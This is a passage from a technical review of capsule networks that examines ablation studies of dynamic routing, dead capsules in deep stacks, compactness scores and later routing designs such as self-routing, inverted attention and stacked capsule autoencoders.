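They attribute CapsNet's lead over ConvNet-FC to its larger kernels. Kernel size explains part of the lead. With 5 × 5 kernels in both networks, the 13-point gap of 2017 shrinks to about 4 points, and with 3 × 3 kernels CapsNet falls behind. But going from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 adds 14 points to CapsNet's accuracy and only 2 to ConvNet-FC's, so CapsNet leads by 9 points when both networks use 7 × 7 kernels. Something else in CapsNet makes larger kernels useful, but the table does not show what it is. Accuracy on the untransformed digits also varies between the table's rows, from about 96% to 99%.

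ConvNet-Avg is the most accurate network at every kernel size. With 3 × 3 kernels, each number it averages depends on only 5 × 5 pixels, a fragment of a stroke, but it still classifies 86.6% of the transformed digits correctly. With 11 × 11 kernels, each number depends on 21 × 21 pixels, enough for an entire digit, and accuracy falls. Perhaps the network starts to learn whole upright shapes instead of strokes that are still recognizable after a rotation.

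### Overlapping digits

Overlapping digits were the best case for dynamic routing in 2017, and Gu and colleagues confirmed that routing helps there. They trained on six million MultiMNIST images, a tenth of the original number, and this time changed one thing at a time in CapsNet itself:

| Change to CapsNet | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 94.03% | 93.26 ± 0.24% |
| uniform couplings | 90.28% | 90.07 ± 0.29% |
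| shared matrices | 86.92% | 86.44 ± 0.37% |
| no squashing | 87.71% | 87.24 ± 0.53% |
| decoder receives all class capsules | 93.83% | 93.19 ± 0.30% |
| no decoder | 90.28% | 90.17 ± 0.26% |
| binary cross-entropy loss | 91.64% | 91.19 ± 0.35% |

Routing gives a 3.2-point benefit, about ten times the variation between runs. The decoder, with its extra information about the separate digits, gives almost the same benefit.

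Sharing the matrices, which rescued CapsNet on affNIST, does the most harm here. ConvNet-Avg also does much worse than CapsNet on this task, although the paper gives no figure. Hinton's objection to pooling holds for overlapping digits, because pooling over the whole image preserves which strokes occur but not which of them lie together, and many pairs of digits share similar strokes.

ConvNet-FC is a convolutional network that keeps the positions by feeding its whole last feature map into a fully connected layer. Gu and colleagues gave it larger kernels and fewer fully connected units to make it comparable in size to CapsNet. It reached 97.11% accuracy, against 95.18% for CapsNet, which is 40% fewer mistakes. It was also more accurate than CapsNet at every training set size they tried. So although routing improves CapsNet on overlapping digits, a network can learn to separate them without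 capsules.

The larger kernels may not be the reason for this result. In the supplement, Gu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10% more training images. As kernel size increased from 3 × 3 to 11 × 11, CapsNet's score rose from 76.0% to 82.0%, while ConvNet-FC's stayed between 85.2% and 85.8%. The convolutional network that lost to CapsNet on overlapping digits in 2017 had a different design, and its first layer already used 9 × 9 kernels. Unlike ConvNet-FC, it also pooled after each of its two convolutional layers, and this difference may account for part of the reversal.

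### Capacity or agreement

Gu and colleagues attribute CapsNet's good performance on overlapping digits to its modeling capacity, the range of functions it can represent. They say that the separate matrices and the routing both add capacity.

The training accuracies are consistent with the explanation that CapsNet lacks capacity without routing. The unrouted network classifies only 90.28% of its training images correctly, hardly more than its test accuracy, so it underfits the data. Capacity would be a poor explanation if the network had memorized its training images but failed on new ones.

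But the same numbers would appear if routing worked exactly as Sabour and colleagues intended, so attributing them to capacity doesn't explain how the network achieves them. A network that can send the same stroke to different digits in different images has, by definition, more capacity than one that cannot. Routing adds no learned weights, so whatever capacity it adds comes from recomputing the couplings for each image, and in this network agreement determines the couplings.

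The matrix ablation has a similar problem. Sharing the matrices removes 4.1 million of CapsNet's 11.4 million weights, but it also removes information about where each vote came from. Either change could have caused the drop of almost 7 points.

To separate the effect of capacity from that of agreement, an experiment would need a control in which the couplings still change with the image but do not depend on agreement. A small learned network could compute them from each child's output. If this control did as well as dynamic routing on MultiMNIST, agreement would be unnecessary. Because the source of every pixel in these images is known, another test could check whether the strokes of each digit send their votes to that digit's capsule. The 2021 paper includes neither test, so it shows that image-dependent couplings help with overlapping digits, but not that they help by sorting parts into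 wholes.

### A score for readable capsules

In the 2017 CapsNet, changing one number in a class capsule made the decoder draw a wider or thicker digit. Gu and colleagues built up to CapsNet in steps to find out which component caused this. ConvNet-R has CapsNet's convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 160 units, and a decoder that receives all 160. ConvNet-CR divides the units into ten groups of 16 and passes only the correct digit's group to the decoder. ConvNet-CR-SF adds squashing, which makes it identical to CapsNet without routing, and the last step adds routing.

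For each network they measured how many of a capsule's numbers respond when one property of the image changes. They take a digit, make a series of copies that differ only in, say, rotation, and compute the variance of each number in the correct class's vector across the series. Let $p_d$ be the share of the total variance that belongs to number $d$. The compactness score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of these shares from equal shares, which for 16 numbers is

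$$\text{score} = \sum_{d=1}^{16} p_d \ln(16\,p_d)$$

If rotation changes only one number, the score is ln 16 ≈ 2.77. If it changes two numbers equally, the score is ln 8 ≈ 2.08, and if it changes all 16 equally, the score is 0. The averages on MNIST were:

| Property | ConvNet-R | ConvNet-CR | ConvNet-CR-SF | CapsNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.0003 | 0.0028 | 0.0325 | 0.0031 |
| Horizontal shift | 0.0016 | 0.0038 | 0.2010 | 0.0107 |
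| Vertical shift | 0.0009 | 0.0032 | 0.3192 | 0.0464 |
| Scale | 0.0004 | 0.0052 | 0.0146 | 0.0026 |
| Horizontal shear | 0.0003 | 0.0058 | 0.0476 | 0.0098 |
| Vertical shear | 0.0007 | 0.0022 | 0.0506 | 0.0021 |

Giving the decoder one class at a time raises every score, and squashing raises them further. Adding routing then lowers every score by a factor of 5 to 24. The Fashion-MNIST results in the supplement follow the same pattern, with routing lowering scores by a factor of about 3 to 11.

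The decoder's drawings are consistent with the scores. Changing a single number by as much as 8 in either direction had little visible effect on ConvNet-R's drawings, while changes of up to 0.2 were enough to visibly alter CapsNet's. When the decoder receives only one class's numbers, the choice of class already identifies the digit, so the numbers can encode how it was written. Squashing keeps each vector shorter than 1, so the decoder has to respond to small differences. Gu's thesis also reports that a capsule network still had readable dimensions when attention-based pooling replaced routing.

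All the scores are low, however, and no network in the table comes close to storing a property in a number of its own. The highest score, 0.32, corresponds to variance spread evenly over about 12 of the 16 numbers, and CapsNet's best score corresponds to 15.

The geometric argument for capsules also does not require a high score. Rotating an object in two dimensions changes four entries of its pose matrix, the sines and cosines, not counting the entries for its position. A capsule with a perfect pose matrix would therefore score lower for rotation than one that stored the angle as a single number, although both would be equivariant. The experiment is good evidence that readable dimensions come from the decoder and the squashing, but routing's low scores do not show that it damages the pose.

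### No single winner, and other kinds of routing

Gu and colleagues found no single convolutional network that beats CapsNet on all three tests. ConvNet-Avg beats CapsNet on transformed digits (affNIST) but loses to it on overlapping ones. ConvNet-FC with large kernels beats CapsNet on overlapping digits, but ConvNet-FC did poorly on affNIST at every kernel size with a published score. The network with the most compact representation is effectively a CapsNet. Their conclusion that capsule networks are not more robust means that for each test some fairly simple convolutional network does better.

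The tests also use small images of digits, apart from the compactness scores on Fashion-MNIST. Results may differ on images of toys, such as those in smallNORB. In *An Efficient Agreement Mechanism in CapsNets By Pairwise Product*, Zhao, Wang and Huang (2020) trained a capsule network with a deep convolutional front end on that dataset. Going from one pass of dynamic routing to three raised accuracy from 91.7% to 93.4%, and adding a second pass of EM routing raised it from 91.3% to 93.6%. These gains are modest given standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points over three runs, but they go against the null result Paik and colleagues reported on the same dataset.

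The main limitation of the 2021 experiments is that they cover only dynamic routing. For EM routing, the 2021 paper lists 93.1% on affNIST, only a point below ConvNet-Avg, and cites the 2018 paper by Hinton and colleagues. The published version of that 2018 paper has no affNIST result. The figure seems to come from its peer review discussion. A reviewer of Lenssen and colleagues' paper on group equivariant capsules wrote in 2018 that the EM routing team had reported 6.9% test error on affNIST (93.1% accuracy) "in the rebuttal section". Later papers copied the number into their tables without giving its origin.

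The result is therefore a real one from the original team, but the team did not publish a description of the experiment. Zhao, Wang and Huang also list it. In their own network, EM routing ran into numerical problems and scored only 78.3%. Dynamic routing scored 92.1% in the same network, 13 points more than in CapsNet, so the layers below the capsules can matter more than whether the network uses routing.

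Two other capsule results complicate the ranking. *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (2019), which the 2021 table includes, reports 92.2% on affNIST for a network that learned without labels. The table omits *Capsule Routing via Variational Bayes*, though the 2021 paper cites it elsewhere. The variational Bayes network is related to the EM routing design and has about 170,000 weights. It reached 96.9% on affNIST when its accuracy on untransformed digits matched that of the other networks, and 98.1% after full training. At 96.9%, it beats ConvNet-Avg by almost 3 points with a thirtieth of the weights.

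This capsule network uses coordinate addition, batch normalization (which rescales the numbers inside a network to keep training stable), and three convolutional layers instead of two. Its designers found that the number of routing passes affected training time more than test error. They did not test the network on affNIST with uniform couplings.

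## 2023: the search for part-whole trees in trained networks

A network can classify images well without breaking them into parts and wholes, so accuracy alone cannot show whether trained capsule networks form parse trees. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch, Giesen and Laue looked for the trees directly. A tree with several levels needs several capsule layers, and earlier researchers had trouble when they added layers.

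### Early trouble with depth

A few weeks after the CapsNet paper appeared, Xi, Bing and Jin tried to adapt the network to CIFAR-10 (*Capsule Network Performance on Complex Data*, 2017). The MNIST design reached 68.93% accuracy after 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Adding a convolutional layer and combining four networks raised this to 71.50%. Adding a capsule layer instead lowered it to 10.11%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes.

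Ren and colleagues blamed the coupling coefficients for vanishing gradients in stacked capsule layers, so they removed the coefficients. Without them, each parent sums its votes, adds its output to every vote, and repeats. The output points in the same direction as the sum, so extra passes lengthen the sum without changing its direction. They therefore reduced the procedure to one pass with a constant multiplier. Layers stack better this way, but the method gives up routing by agreement because a parent can no longer give more weight to votes that agree.

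Rawlinson, Ahmed and Kowadlo (2018), in *Sparse Unsupervised Capsules Generalize Better*, raised a different concern, about what hidden capsules would learn. They trained a version of CapsNet only to reconstruct digits, with no labels and with every top capsule feeding the decoder. The reconstructions were good, but every capsule contributed a little to every image, and leaving one out made little difference. The couplings also became more uniform. Labels give each top capsule in CapsNet an identity, and Rawlinson and colleagues predicted that hidden capsules, which have no labels, would fail to specialize within a few layers.

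They restored specialization by silencing all but the few capsules that received the most support from routing. A classifier trained on this network's outputs reached 90% on affNIST, but this is not comparable with CapsNet's 79% because the classifier's training data included outputs for transformed digits. When trained only on outputs for ordinary MNIST digits, it scored 17%.

Depth did not always cause a collapse. In *Assessing Capsule Networks With Biased Data*, Ferrarini, Ehsan and colleagues (2019) trained a network with three capsule layers above the primary capsules on affNIST, and it classified 99.3% of MNIST digits correctly. It recognized digits enlarged beyond the training range better than networks with one or two such layers did, but it did worse on shrunken digits. The networks also differed in width.

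### Whether the routes depend on the image

Mitterreiter and colleagues trained 121 architectures with dynamic routing, 81 for affNIST and 40 for CIFAR-10, with one to eight routing layers. They tested two assumptions behind the parse tree. The first is that the couplings link parts to wholes, so a part's route should change when the part belongs to a different object. The second is that an active capsule stands for an entity in the image, so its activation should not depend on viewpoint.

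To test the first assumption, they measured how much a child's couplings vary between images. Their reference point is a child that always sends its whole vote to one parent and chooses each of its $n$ parents equally often. Each coupling is then 1 in a fraction $1/n$ of the images and 0 in the rest, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\frac1n(1-\frac1n)}$. For a real child $i$, they divide the standard deviation of each coupling by this value and average over the parents:

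$$\text{dyr}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\text{std}(c_{ij})}{\sqrt{\frac1n\left(1-\frac1n\right)}},\qquad \text{dys}_i = n\cdot\text{dyr}_i$$

They call dyr the dynamic routing coefficient and interpret dys as the expected number of parents the child uses. With four parents, the reference standard deviation is 0.433, and five possible children would score as follows:

| Behavior of the child | Standard deviations of its four couplings | dys |
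|---|---|---|
| Chooses all four parents equally often | 0.433, 0.433, 0.433, 0.433 | 4.00 |
| Alternates between two parents | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2.31 |
| Chooses one parent 90% of the time and another 10% | 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0 | 1.39 |
| Always chooses the same parent | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Always divides its vote equally | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The score therefore measures variation and is not a count. A child with exactly two parents can score 2.31, and one with a single fixed parent scores 0.

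The main experiment used a network with five capsule layers, with 16 capsules in each of the first four and ten in the last. The researchers trained ten copies on shifted MNIST digits until each reached 99.2% accuracy, then examined them on affNIST. In the table, a live capsule is one that responds to at least some images.

| Capsule layer | Live capsules | Active per image | Average length | dys toward the next layer |
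|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (primary) | 16.0 of 16 | 16.0 | 0.95 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 14.9 of 16 | 11.2 | 0.32 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 7.0 of 16 | 5.6 | 0.18 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 5.9 of 16 | 3.5 | 0.12 | 3.78 |
| 5 (classes) | 10.0 of 10 | 3.1 | 0.15 | – |

Children in the second and third layers have fewer than two effective targets by this measure. A child in the second layer has about seven live parents. It would score 1.71, almost exactly the measured average, if it sent its whole vote to one of them for 90% of images and to another for the rest. Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that once a capsule is active, its route is mostly predetermined. They attribute the greater variation in the last layer's routes to the class labels.

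A network with fixed routes could still represent part-whole trees. If a certain curve occurs only in loops, its capsule should always route to the loop capsule, and the tree could differ between images if different capsules were active. But the primary capsules were active for every image, so the lowest level did not distinguish images by which parts were present.

Variation alone doesn't prove that there is a tree either. *Learning Compositional Structures for Deep Learning* (2020) points out that each child needs one clearly dominant parent within an image, which dynamic routing does not always produce. Couplings can also vary too much between images, as they do in CapsNet, whose only routed layer leads to the classes. Renzulli and colleagues measured how much its rounded coupling patterns varied among digits that the network assigned to the same class. After one epoch, the couplings were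 still nearly equal and the entropy of the patterns was 1.83 bits, but accuracy was already 97.5%. After 190 epochs, the entropy was 9.41 bits, close to the 10 bits that about a thousand images would give if each had its own pattern. A useful tree for the digit 4 should vary less from one 4 to the next.

### Whether activations survive a change of viewpoint

For the other assumption, Mitterreiter and colleagues recorded a capsule's length for each of $k$ images, then again after rotating, shearing, scaling or shifting those images. They compared the two lists of lengths, $v^{(1)}$ and $v^{(2)}$, by

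$$\frac{v^{(1)}\cdot v^{(2)}}{\|v^{(1)}\|\,\|v^{(2)}\|}$$

and averaged the result over the capsules in a layer. If the transformation leaves every activation unchanged, the score is 1. If a capsule has lengths 0.9 and 0.1 for two images and the transformation swaps them, the score is 0.18/0.82 ≈ 0.22.

The score fell as the transformations became stronger, in every intermediate layer and for every type of transformation. This is good evidence against viewpoint invariance because the test is lenient: the score would stay at 1 even if a transformation halved all of a capsule's lengths.

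The result is harder to interpret for primary capsules. In the main network their average length is 0.95, and comparing two lists of numbers near 1 gives a score close to 1 whatever the images show, so the score cannot fall much. The score also fell for the primary capsules of the original CapsNet, but a lower score after a shift is not a failure there, because those capsules use place-coding, in which shifting a digit is supposed to activate capsules at other grid positions.

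### How capsules die

The table of layers also shows that many capsules stopped responding. Mitterreiter and colleagues call a capsule dead if both the average and the standard deviation of its length over all images are close to zero. In the main network, 56% of capsules in the third layer and 63% in the fourth were dead. The paper gives 84% as the highest rate in its other experiments, but its appendix lists an affNIST network with 29 of 32 capsules (91%) dead in one layer.

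The gradients explain why a dead capsule tends to stay dead. A child's vote is $\hat u_{j|i}=W_{ij}u_i$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat u_{j|i}}\,u_i^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i}=\sum_j W_{ij}^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat u_{j|i}}$$

The gradient for the transformation matrix is proportional to the capsule's output, and the gradient for the output is proportional to the matrix. Suppose the output and the matrix are single numbers and the gradient for the vote is $g$. If both are 0.01, each receives a gradient of only 0.01$g$. If both are zero, their gradients are also zero and neither can change.

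A capsule is trapped only if its output and its weight are both small. If the output is 0 and the weight is 1, the weight receives no gradient, but the output receives the full $g$, which can revive the capsule through the weights below it. The formulas show that a silent capsule can get stuck, but not that it must. In training, however, capsules whose length reached zero did not recover, and the gradients for the matrices leading into and out of them also approached zero.

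Routing probably contributes to this. A parent with almost no output has almost no agreement with any vote, so its children shift their couplings to other parents. Suppose a child has two possible parents, one inactive and the other with an agreement of 0.5 in every pass. The child's coupling to the inactive parent is 0.27 after three passes and 0.011 after ten, the number Mitterreiter and colleagues used. The gradient that could reactivate this parent is multiplied by that coupling.

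Class capsules avoid this because the margin loss acts on them directly. If a class is present and its capsule has a length near zero, the loss has a gradient of size 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 with respect to the capsule's output. The loss has no such term for hidden capsules. The paper also defines their totals without the learned bias that helped Peer and colleagues train deeper networks.

Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2023), in *Vanishing Activations*, tested whether the problem was specific to dynamic routing. They trained networks with EM routing, variational Bayes routing and self-routing, each with one to ten convolutional capsule layers, on five datasets. Deeper networks had more dead capsules and lower accuracy. In a ten-layer EM network trained on photographs of ten dog breeds, many capsules were active after the first epoch, but all were dead after 50 epochs, and accuracy was 11.9%. A three-layer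 EM network trained on MNIST kept its capsules active and reached 98.7% accuracy.

The self-routing networks, which do not rely on agreement, also degraded, though the least. Agreement may therefore make the problem worse, but it cannot be the only cause. Everett and colleagues suspect the repeated multiplication by small activations. They count a capsule as dead if its average activation is 0.01 or less, which is a looser definition than the one Mitterreiter and colleagues used. A capsule that is fully active for one image in a hundred and inactive for the rest would count as dead, although it might be useful.

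### Dead capsules and accuracy

Mitterreiter and colleagues argue that networks with uniform routing are more accurate because dead capsules waste parameters. Their appendix supports the accuracy claim only for affNIST. For each dataset, it compares the 21 best routed architectures with the same architectures under uniform routing. On affNIST, uniform routing is more accurate in all 21 cases, by 3 to 8 points. On CIFAR-10, it ties twice and is less accurate in the other 19 cases, although the paper cites the tables for both datasets as evidence for uniform routing.

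In three of the CIFAR-10 cases, the uniform network reached 13% to 21% accuracy, while the routed one reached 66% to 76%. All three pairs of networks had three or four routing layers, so routing may have helped those networks train at all. The lists rank architectures by their routed accuracy, which favors routing slightly, but that cannot explain gaps of 45 points or more. Many capsules also died in the routed CIFAR-10 networks, so dead capsules do not necessarily make a routed network worse than a uniform one.

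With more than two routing layers, the routed networks became less accurate on both datasets. The table gives the accuracy of the best one at each depth:

| Routing layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| affNIST | 88% | 88% | 86% | 85% | 84% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78% | 79% | 77% | 69% | 49% | 43% |

Other designs have handled depth better by adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input around it and give the gradients a second path. *Training Deep Capsule Networks with Residual Connections* (2021) cites a network with 16 convolutional capsule layers that reached 92.74% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 2023 results therefore do not show a general limit on the depth of capsule networks.

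### Whether labels could teach a tree

Mitterreiter and colleagues replaced the squashing function of the 2017 design with one that Xi and colleagues had proposed, which gives a total of length $z$ an output of length $1-e^{-z}$. A total of length 0.1 then produces an output of length 0.095 instead of 0.0099, so small signals survive more layers. With the original function, deep networks would probably have lost even more capsules. Xi and colleagues had found that their function performed much worse than the original in CapsNet, which has only one routed layer.

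Using ten passes probably increased the number of dead capsules, but it should also have raised routing diversity, because couplings near 0 and 1 can vary more than couplings near their average. The extra passes are therefore unlikely to have caused the low diversity.

The new backbone, the set of convolutional layers below the capsules, matters more. In the affNIST networks it shrinks the grid to a single position, so each primary capsule covers the whole image. Sixteen capsules of eight numbers each then have to describe an entire digit, so there is little reason for any of them to be inactive. CapsNet has 1,152 primary capsules for a smaller image, and each covers only a patch, so the finding that all primary capsules are always active may not hold for it.

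Training these networks to classify digits does not require them to form a part-whole tree. The labels specify the digit but not its strokes, and any hidden arrangement that identifies the digit satisfies the margin loss. The decoder does not require parts either, because it reconstructs the digit from one class capsule. A network can also classify a single digit without grouping its strokes. The 2023 experiments are good evidence that labels and dynamic routing did not produce a tree in these networks. They don't show whether routing could build one if the training objective rewarded finding parts.

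Results from networks trained without labels are mixed. *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* learns parts and objects by reconstruction, and its object capsules separated the classes of MNIST and SVHN well. It did poorly on CIFAR-10 because it could not model the backgrounds. In *3D Point Capsule Networks* (2018), capsules learned to reconstruct three-dimensional shapes and came to specialize in local regions of the surface. When the researchers replaced dynamic routing with a simple layer, the capsules spread across the whole shape and the reconstructions got worse.

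This is the opposite of what Rawlinson and colleagues found with digits, and it suggests routing can help capsules specialize. But the evidence for specialization is a picture of ten capsules, and the replacement layer was of a different kind, rather than the same layer with equal couplings.

### The cost compared with self-attention

Mitterreiter and colleagues also compared routing with self-attention, in which a transformer's vectors attend to one another. For $n$ input vectors and $n$ output vectors of $d$ numbers each, they give these growth rates:

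| | Space | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | $d^2$ | $n^2d + nd^2$ |
| Dynamic routing | $n^2d^2$ | $n^2d^2$ |

With 100 vectors of 64 numbers each, the time terms come to about 1 million for self-attention and 41 million for routing. The space terms are 4,096 and 41 million. Routing's terms are larger because a routing layer has a separate $d \times d$ matrix for each pair of capsules, while self-attention applies the same few matrices to every vector. The space column appears to count only these weights, and not the $n^2$ scores that self-attention computes or the $n^2$ votes of $d$ numbers each that routing computes.

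Most of this computation goes into the votes rather than the repeated routing passes, so turning routing off saves relatively little time. In *Examining the Benefits of Capsule Neural Networks* (2020), training CapsNet on MNIST took about 15 hours with routing and 12 without it.

The design in *An Algorithm for Routing Vectors in Sequences* (Heinsen, 2022) can avoid much of this computation and memory use by sharing most of the transformation weights between pairs and never storing the full set of votes. With two passes, this routing layer needed less computation than a self-attention layer for sequences of up to 1,700 vectors, and less memory for up to 800. The growth rates in the table are for the 2017 design and do not apply to every form of routing.

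### ImageNet

ImageNet's standard classification task has 1,000 classes, and researchers usually crop its photographs to 224 × 224 pixels. Mitterreiter and colleagues calculated that CapsNet's layout would need 44 billion weights in its routing layer for images of this size. The best ImageNet accuracy they found for any capsule network was 60.07%, from STAR-Caps (Ahmed and Torresani, 2019), compared with 90.88% for the best transformer-based method and 90.02% for the best convolutional one.

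*Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing* (Zhao and Cheng, 2021) had already reported a better capsule result, 63.87%, with a network that begins with ordinary convolutions. Its routing takes a single pass, forming several votes from the same neighborhood of capsules and giving more weight to groups that agree closely. Even ImageNet tasks with few classes remained hard for capsule networks. *ProtoCaps* (2023), for example, reports 59.0% on the ten dog breeds.

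In 2022, Heinsen's routing reached 86.7% accuracy on the full ImageNet task, but it classified features from a large pretrained transformer whose weights stayed fixed. This shows that routing can work with a thousand classes, but the routing layers did not have to learn parts from pixels, which Mitterreiter and colleagues found to be much of the difficulty.

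## 2019 to 2026: later routing designs and present use

By 2020, critics had identified faults in routing that were specific enough for new designs to address. The repeated passes are slow, couplings polarize, Gaussians shrink onto single votes, and signals fade in deep stacks. Some designers kept agreement but changed the calculations around it. Others dropped the repeated passes or agreement itself.

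### Couplings without agreement

Hahn and colleagues traced two weaknesses of routing to its being a form of unsupervised clustering. Clustering takes a lot of computation, and in a very noisy image the votes for a real object may not form a cluster at all. Their self-routing computes a child's couplings from that child's output alone:

$$c_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\big(W_i^{\text{route}}\,u_i\big)$$

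The extra learned matrix $W_i^{\text{route}}$ gives one score per parent capsule. No score depends on the other votes, so routing needs only one pass. Hahn and colleagues compare this design to a mixture of experts, a network in which a learned gate sets how much each specialized sub-network contributes.

Hahn and colleagues found self-routing more robust to affine transformations and white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and smallNORB, with less computation. One reviewer of their paper called the method "less principled but more successful". Gu, Tresp and Hu's 2021 study lacked a control whose couplings vary between images but do not depend on agreement, and self-routing is close to one. However, none of the three datasets tests overlapping objects, where dynamic routing had helped most and where self-routing has a clear limit. If a loop produces the same child output in an 8 and in a 0, it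 gets the same couplings in both, whatever the other strokes are.

In Marchisio and colleagues' tests of DeepCaps, self-routing was slightly more accurate than equal couplings on affNIST but less accurate on transformed traffic signs and CIFAR-10 images.

### Layer normalization in place of squashing

Tsai and colleagues kept agreement. In their inverted attention, $p_j$ is the parent's current pose and $v_{ij}$ is the child's vote, and each pass computes

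$$r_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\,(p_j\cdot v_{ij}),\qquad p_j \leftarrow \text{LayerNorm}\Big(\sum_i r_{ij}v_{ij}\Big)$$

The coupling $r_{ij}$ depends only on the latest agreement, so extra passes do not automatically sharpen it as they do in dynamic routing. Layer normalization subtracts the average of a capsule's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Before any learned rescaling, this gives every capsule of 16 numbers a length of 4, so its signal cannot fade from layer to layer as it can with squashing.

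The drawback is that length no longer shows whether an entity is present. These capsules have no activation, so the network has to represent an absent entity with a special pose. A linear classifier shared by all the class capsules turns each final pose into a class score.

After one sweep from the bottom layer to the top, all the capsule layers update at the same time, whereas in earlier designs each pair of adjacent layers finished routing before the next pair began. Tsai and colleagues say this makes training more stable.

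Tests of the design used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Each capsule network had either a single convolution below the capsules or a deeper front end built from ResNet blocks. The convolutional networks in the last row are ResNet-18 and a small network with three convolutional layers.

| Network | CIFAR-10, simple | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-100, simple | CIFAR-100, ResNet |
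|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | 84.08% | 92.65% | 56.96% | 71.70% |
| EM routing | 82.19% | 92.15% | 37.73% | 58.08% |
| Inverted attention | 85.17% | 95.14% | 57.32% | 78.02% |
| Convolutional | 87.10% | 95.11% | 62.30% | 77.92% |

The capsule network from Tsai and colleagues beats ResNet-18 by three test images on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100. These results are effectively ties, because they tried one to five routing passes and reported the best result, using the trained model that scored highest on the test set. The saving in weights is more impressive, since the capsule network uses 1.8 million on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 uses 11.2 million. With the simple front end, the small convolutional network beats every capsule network tested.

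The one-pass network in these experiments serves as a control for routing, although the paper does not present it as one. Every parent's pose starts at zero, so all agreements start at zero and the first pass uses equal couplings. On CIFAR-10 with the simple front end, Tsai and colleagues found that their network's accuracy rose with the number of passes, while dynamic routing got slightly worse and EM routing did best with two. Repeating a pass with equal couplings would leave the poses unchanged, so the gain must come from updating the couplings. This is evidence for routing by agreement on photographs, where Paik and colleagues had found no benefit, though it comes from the setting where a plain convolutional network was about two points better.

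Tsai and colleagues also mixed single digits with overlapping pairs in one dataset. Their network reached 85.74% accuracy with vector poses, compared with 83.39% for a dynamic-routing network of the same size and 79.81% for a convolutional network. The convolutional network had the same number of layers and neurons but 19.6 million weights, while the vector-pose network had 42.5 million. With matrix poses and 10 million weights, their network still reached 80.59%.

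### Priors against collapse

*Capsule Routing via Variational Bayes* deals with the Gaussian that shrinks onto one vote. Instead of picking the best-fitting mean and variance, as EM routing does, it treats both as uncertain and starts from a prior belief about them. A simplified formula for one pose number shows the effect:

$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{\nu\,\sigma_0^2 + \sum_i R_{ij}(V_{ij}-\mu_j)^2}{\nu + \sum_i R_{ij}}$$

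Here $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance expected in advance, and $\nu$ is the number of votes this expectation counts as. If both are 1, a parent with a single vote has a variance of 0.5 instead of zero. A parent with 100 votes at an average squared distance of 0.01 from the mean has a variance of about 0.02, which is still low enough to show that the cluster is tight. Gritzman, and Paik and colleagues, had instead added a constant to every variance. A constant of 0.5 would give the single vote the same variance, but it would raise the tight cluster's variance to 0.51 and hide most of the agreement.

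The prior loses influence only when a parent capsule has many children. In the convolutional capsule layers of the 2018 network, each parent has only a few children, so a prior would keep much of its influence.

A network using this procedure beat the previous best result on smallNORB with half as many capsules as earlier networks. The evidence that routing caused the improvement is weak, because the number of routing passes affected training time more than test error. The prior also did not prevent capsules from dying in Everett and colleagues' deeper networks.

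### Routing in one step

Mazzia, Salvetti and Chiaberge (2021), in *Efficient-CapsNet*, replaced the repeated passes with a single attention step. For each parent, they take the scalar product of every pair of votes and add up each vote's products. A softmax across the parents turns these totals into couplings, to which the network adds a learned constant. With votes of $d$ numbers, a child's score for parent $j$ is

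$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i'} \hat u_{j|i}\cdot \hat u_{j|i'} \;=\; \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\;\hat u_{j|i}\cdot\sum_{i'}\hat u_{j|i'}$$

The right-hand side compares the vote with the plain sum of all the votes. Dynamic routing makes the same comparison in its first pass, apart from squashing and scaling, so the new method is nearly equivalent to stopping dynamic routing after two passes. In the earlier example with three children and two parents, the new method couples children 1 and 2 to parent A with strength 0.997. It divides child 3 equally between A and B, because that child's entire score for B comes from comparing its vote with itself.

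Mazzia and colleagues' network has about 160,000 weights, 2% of CapsNet's, and they report results comparable to the best on three datasets. Because they also redesigned the convolutional layers and greatly reduced the number of primary capsules, measuring what the attention step adds would require comparing the network with an otherwise identical version that uses equal couplings.

### Hinton's autoencoders

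Hinton moved away from both dynamic routing and EM routing within two years. *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders*, which he wrote with Adam Kosiorek, Sabour and Yee Whye Teh, describes a two-stage model. In the first stage, a network learns to find parts and their poses in an image by rebuilding the image from small learned templates placed at those poses. In the second, another network proposes a few object capsules from these parts. Each object capsule predicts the poses of its parts, and training rewards predictions that match the poses found in the first stage.

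The predictions now run from wholes to parts, which removes a difficulty with votes. A plain round wheel has no visible orientation, so it cannot predict how a car is tilted, but the car's pose does determine where the wheels should be. Objects still compete to explain the parts, but they do so in the training objective, where their predictions form a mixture. An ordinary encoder learns to infer the objects directly, which the paper gives as a difference from previous capsule networks, so the network can process an image without iterating.

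Training also uses no labels. When the researchers grouped images by which object capsules were present, the groups matched the digit classes with 98.7% accuracy on MNIST and 55% on SVHN. These results support the design as a whole, but they don't include a comparison with routing on the same parts.

### GLOM

In *How to Represent Part-Whole Hierarchies in a Neural Network* (2021), Hinton gave up routing between capsules and proposed a system called GLOM. He states at the outset that the paper does not describe a working system. GLOM is meant to let a network with fixed connections represent a parse tree that differs from image to image. Capsule networks do this by setting aside neurons for each type of part and choosing among them for every image.

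Hinton objects that this forces a hard decision about what counts as a type. An eye and a car's headlight look alike and relate to their wholes in similar ways. If one capsule represents both, its identity no longer indicates whether the whole is a face or a car, but if each has its own capsule, neither capsule can use what the other has learned.

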